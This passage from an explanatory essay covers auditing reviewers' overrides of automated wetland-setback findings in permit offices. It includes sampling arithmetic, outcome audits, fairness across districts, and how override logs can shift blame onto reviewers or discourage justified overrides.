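| Better tool, poor overrides | 20 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 30 |

The reason is that one number depends on three unknowns. Let *N* be the number of findings, *e* the number of errors, *d* the share of errors that reviewers correct, and *f* the share of correct findings they wrongly change. Then

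override rate = [e × d + (N − e) × f] / N

A falling override rate is just as ambiguous. If overrides drop from 30 to 15, the tool may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped checking its findings.

A random check of findings that reviewers left unchanged can tell the first two situations apart. Each has 970 such findings. In the first, none is wrong, so a sample of 100 would contain no errors. In the second, 70 are wrong, so the sample would contain about seven errors on average, and the chance of it containing none is less than 1 in 2,000. As with the sampling described earlier, the checkers need evidence that the reviewers lacked.

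The sample also gives an estimate of d. If seven of the 100 findings are wrong, about 68 of the 970 probably are. That would mean reviewers corrected 30 of about 98 errors, or 31%. This estimate is rough, because the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 3% to 14%, which puts d between about 18% and 52%. Still, it is low enough to show that the reviewers are missing many errors.

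In the third situation, the auditor also needs to check the overrides. Only 10 of the 970 unchanged findings are wrong, so a sample of 100 would contain about one error and look fairly good. But 20 of the 30 overrides replaced a correct finding with a wrong one. With so few overrides, the auditor can check them all.

### Outcome audits and comparisons

An *outcome audit* compares earlier findings with facts established later. For a setback, the auditor could send a surveyor to a random sample of sites after the agency has decided the permits. Unlike an auditor of bail decisions, the surveyor can check refusals too, by measuring the distance from the proposed house site to the wetland.

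The surveyor should visit before the ground work starts if possible, because construction can drain or bury the wetland's edge. Otherwise, the surveyor should use photographs from before construction. The auditor also has to allow for changes in the wetland since the decision, because later spread doesn't prove that the reviewer was wrong.

At the earlier price of $2,000 per survey, 100 surveys would cost $200,000, which is a lot for a small city. But if each false "no conflict" costs $20,000, the 70 errors in the second situation would cost $1.4 million. A cheaper audit could use recent photographs for every site in the sample and pay for surveys only where the photographs leave doubt.

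Once auditors know which results are wrong, they can compare reviewers fairly. Suppose one reviewer overrides 10 of 500 findings and another overrides 30 of 500. Chance alone is unlikely to produce a gap this large, though it could easily explain 2 overrides against 6 if each had reviewed only 100 findings. But the second reviewer may handle more sites along streams. The agency can reduce the effect of such differences by assigning similar files at random or by comparing only sites at similar distances from a mapped wetland.

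Comparing neighbourhoods can reveal that errors are corrected unequally even if the software is equally accurate in each. Suppose reviewers override 8% of "conflict" findings in a wealthy district and 2% in a poorer one, and all these overrides are right. An audit then finds that 1% of the remaining "conflict" findings are wrong in the wealthy district and 7% in the poorer one. Before review, about 9% of "conflict" findings were wrong in both districts. Reviewers corrected nearly all the errors in the wealthy district but missed most of them in the poorer one, perhaps because more applicants in the wealthy district could afford a survey.

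The override rates alone would have suggested that the map was worse in the wealthy district, and the agency might have spent money on new mapping there. That money would be better spent on surveys in the poorer district when a "conflict" finding is close to the limit.

### When the reviewer takes the blame

A log that names the reviewer beside every result makes the reviewer the easiest person to blame. Madeleine Clare Elish's article *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes cases where a human operator with limited control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish named the problem after a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

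Permit offices could easily create one. Suppose ten reviewers each work 160 hours a month and must confirm all 22,000 findings in the earlier example. They have about four minutes per finding, even if they do nothing else. If a reviewer confirms a false "no conflict" because the only map on the screen showed 33 m, a log with only the reviewer's name and the word "confirmed" would point to the wrong person.

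Override records should contain enough detail to trace an error to whoever could have prevented it. The software supplier should answer for a faulty measurement, and the agency for a rule it encoded wrongly, a map it chose badly or a workload that left no time to check. The reviewer should answer for ignoring an obvious conflict, if there was time to examine it. The AERIUS ruling similarly placed the duty to explain on the ministers responsible for the programme's assumptions, and not only on the province that signed the permits.

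A log alone can't secure this division of responsibility. Agencies should write suppliers' duties into contracts, including a duty to correct errors and help find other affected permits. Someone outside the permitting department should investigate serious mistakes, because a manager who set the workload has an interest in blaming the reviewer.

### When the log discourages overrides

Reviewers may also avoid justified overrides if each one invites questions. Evidence from bail suggests that people find it safer to follow an algorithm's recommendation, and a log could strengthen that tendency. Suppose logging lowers d from 0.66 to 0.5. Reviewers would then correct eight fewer of 50 false "no conflict" findings, which would cost $160,000 at $20,000 per error. No trial appears to have measured this effect in permit offices, so the size of the drop is an assumption.

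An agency can reduce the risk by logging confirmations as well and including them in audits, so that agreeing with the tool is no longer the safe choice. It should not set targets for override rates or use them to rank staff. It should judge an override on the evidence available when it was made. If the survey in the invented case later proved wrong, the reviewer would still have acted properly in relying on it, unless there was a visible reason to doubt it.

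Lerner and Tetlock's review of experiments, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), found that having to justify a judgement doesn't always improve it. People think most carefully when they know in advance that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know, and who care about accuracy and how the judgement was reached. By that standard, an independent auditor who samples both overrides and confirmations is a much better audience than a supervisor who obviously wants fast approvals.

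The agency can also measure the log's effect by running the seeded-error test before and after introducing it. If reviewers catch fewer planted errors afterward, the agency should simplify the form or change how managers use the results.

### When reviewers write for the log

Some rationales will describe the reasoning an auditor wants to see instead of the reasoning that led to the decision. A reviewer might decide on instinct, then look for a supporting document and write as if the decision had been based on it.

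Auditors can counter this by checking the evidence rather than the quality of the writing. They can see whether the survey arrived before the override, whether it gives 28 m, and whether the same paragraph appears in dozens of unrelated files. They can also hide the decision and ask another reviewer to infer it from the rationale and the evidence. If that reviewer can't tell what the decision was, the rationale doesn't support it.

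These checks can't reveal a reviewer's motive, but permit decisions often don't depend on it. A reviewer who orders a survey only because the log requires evidence still learns that the house is 28 m from the wetland.
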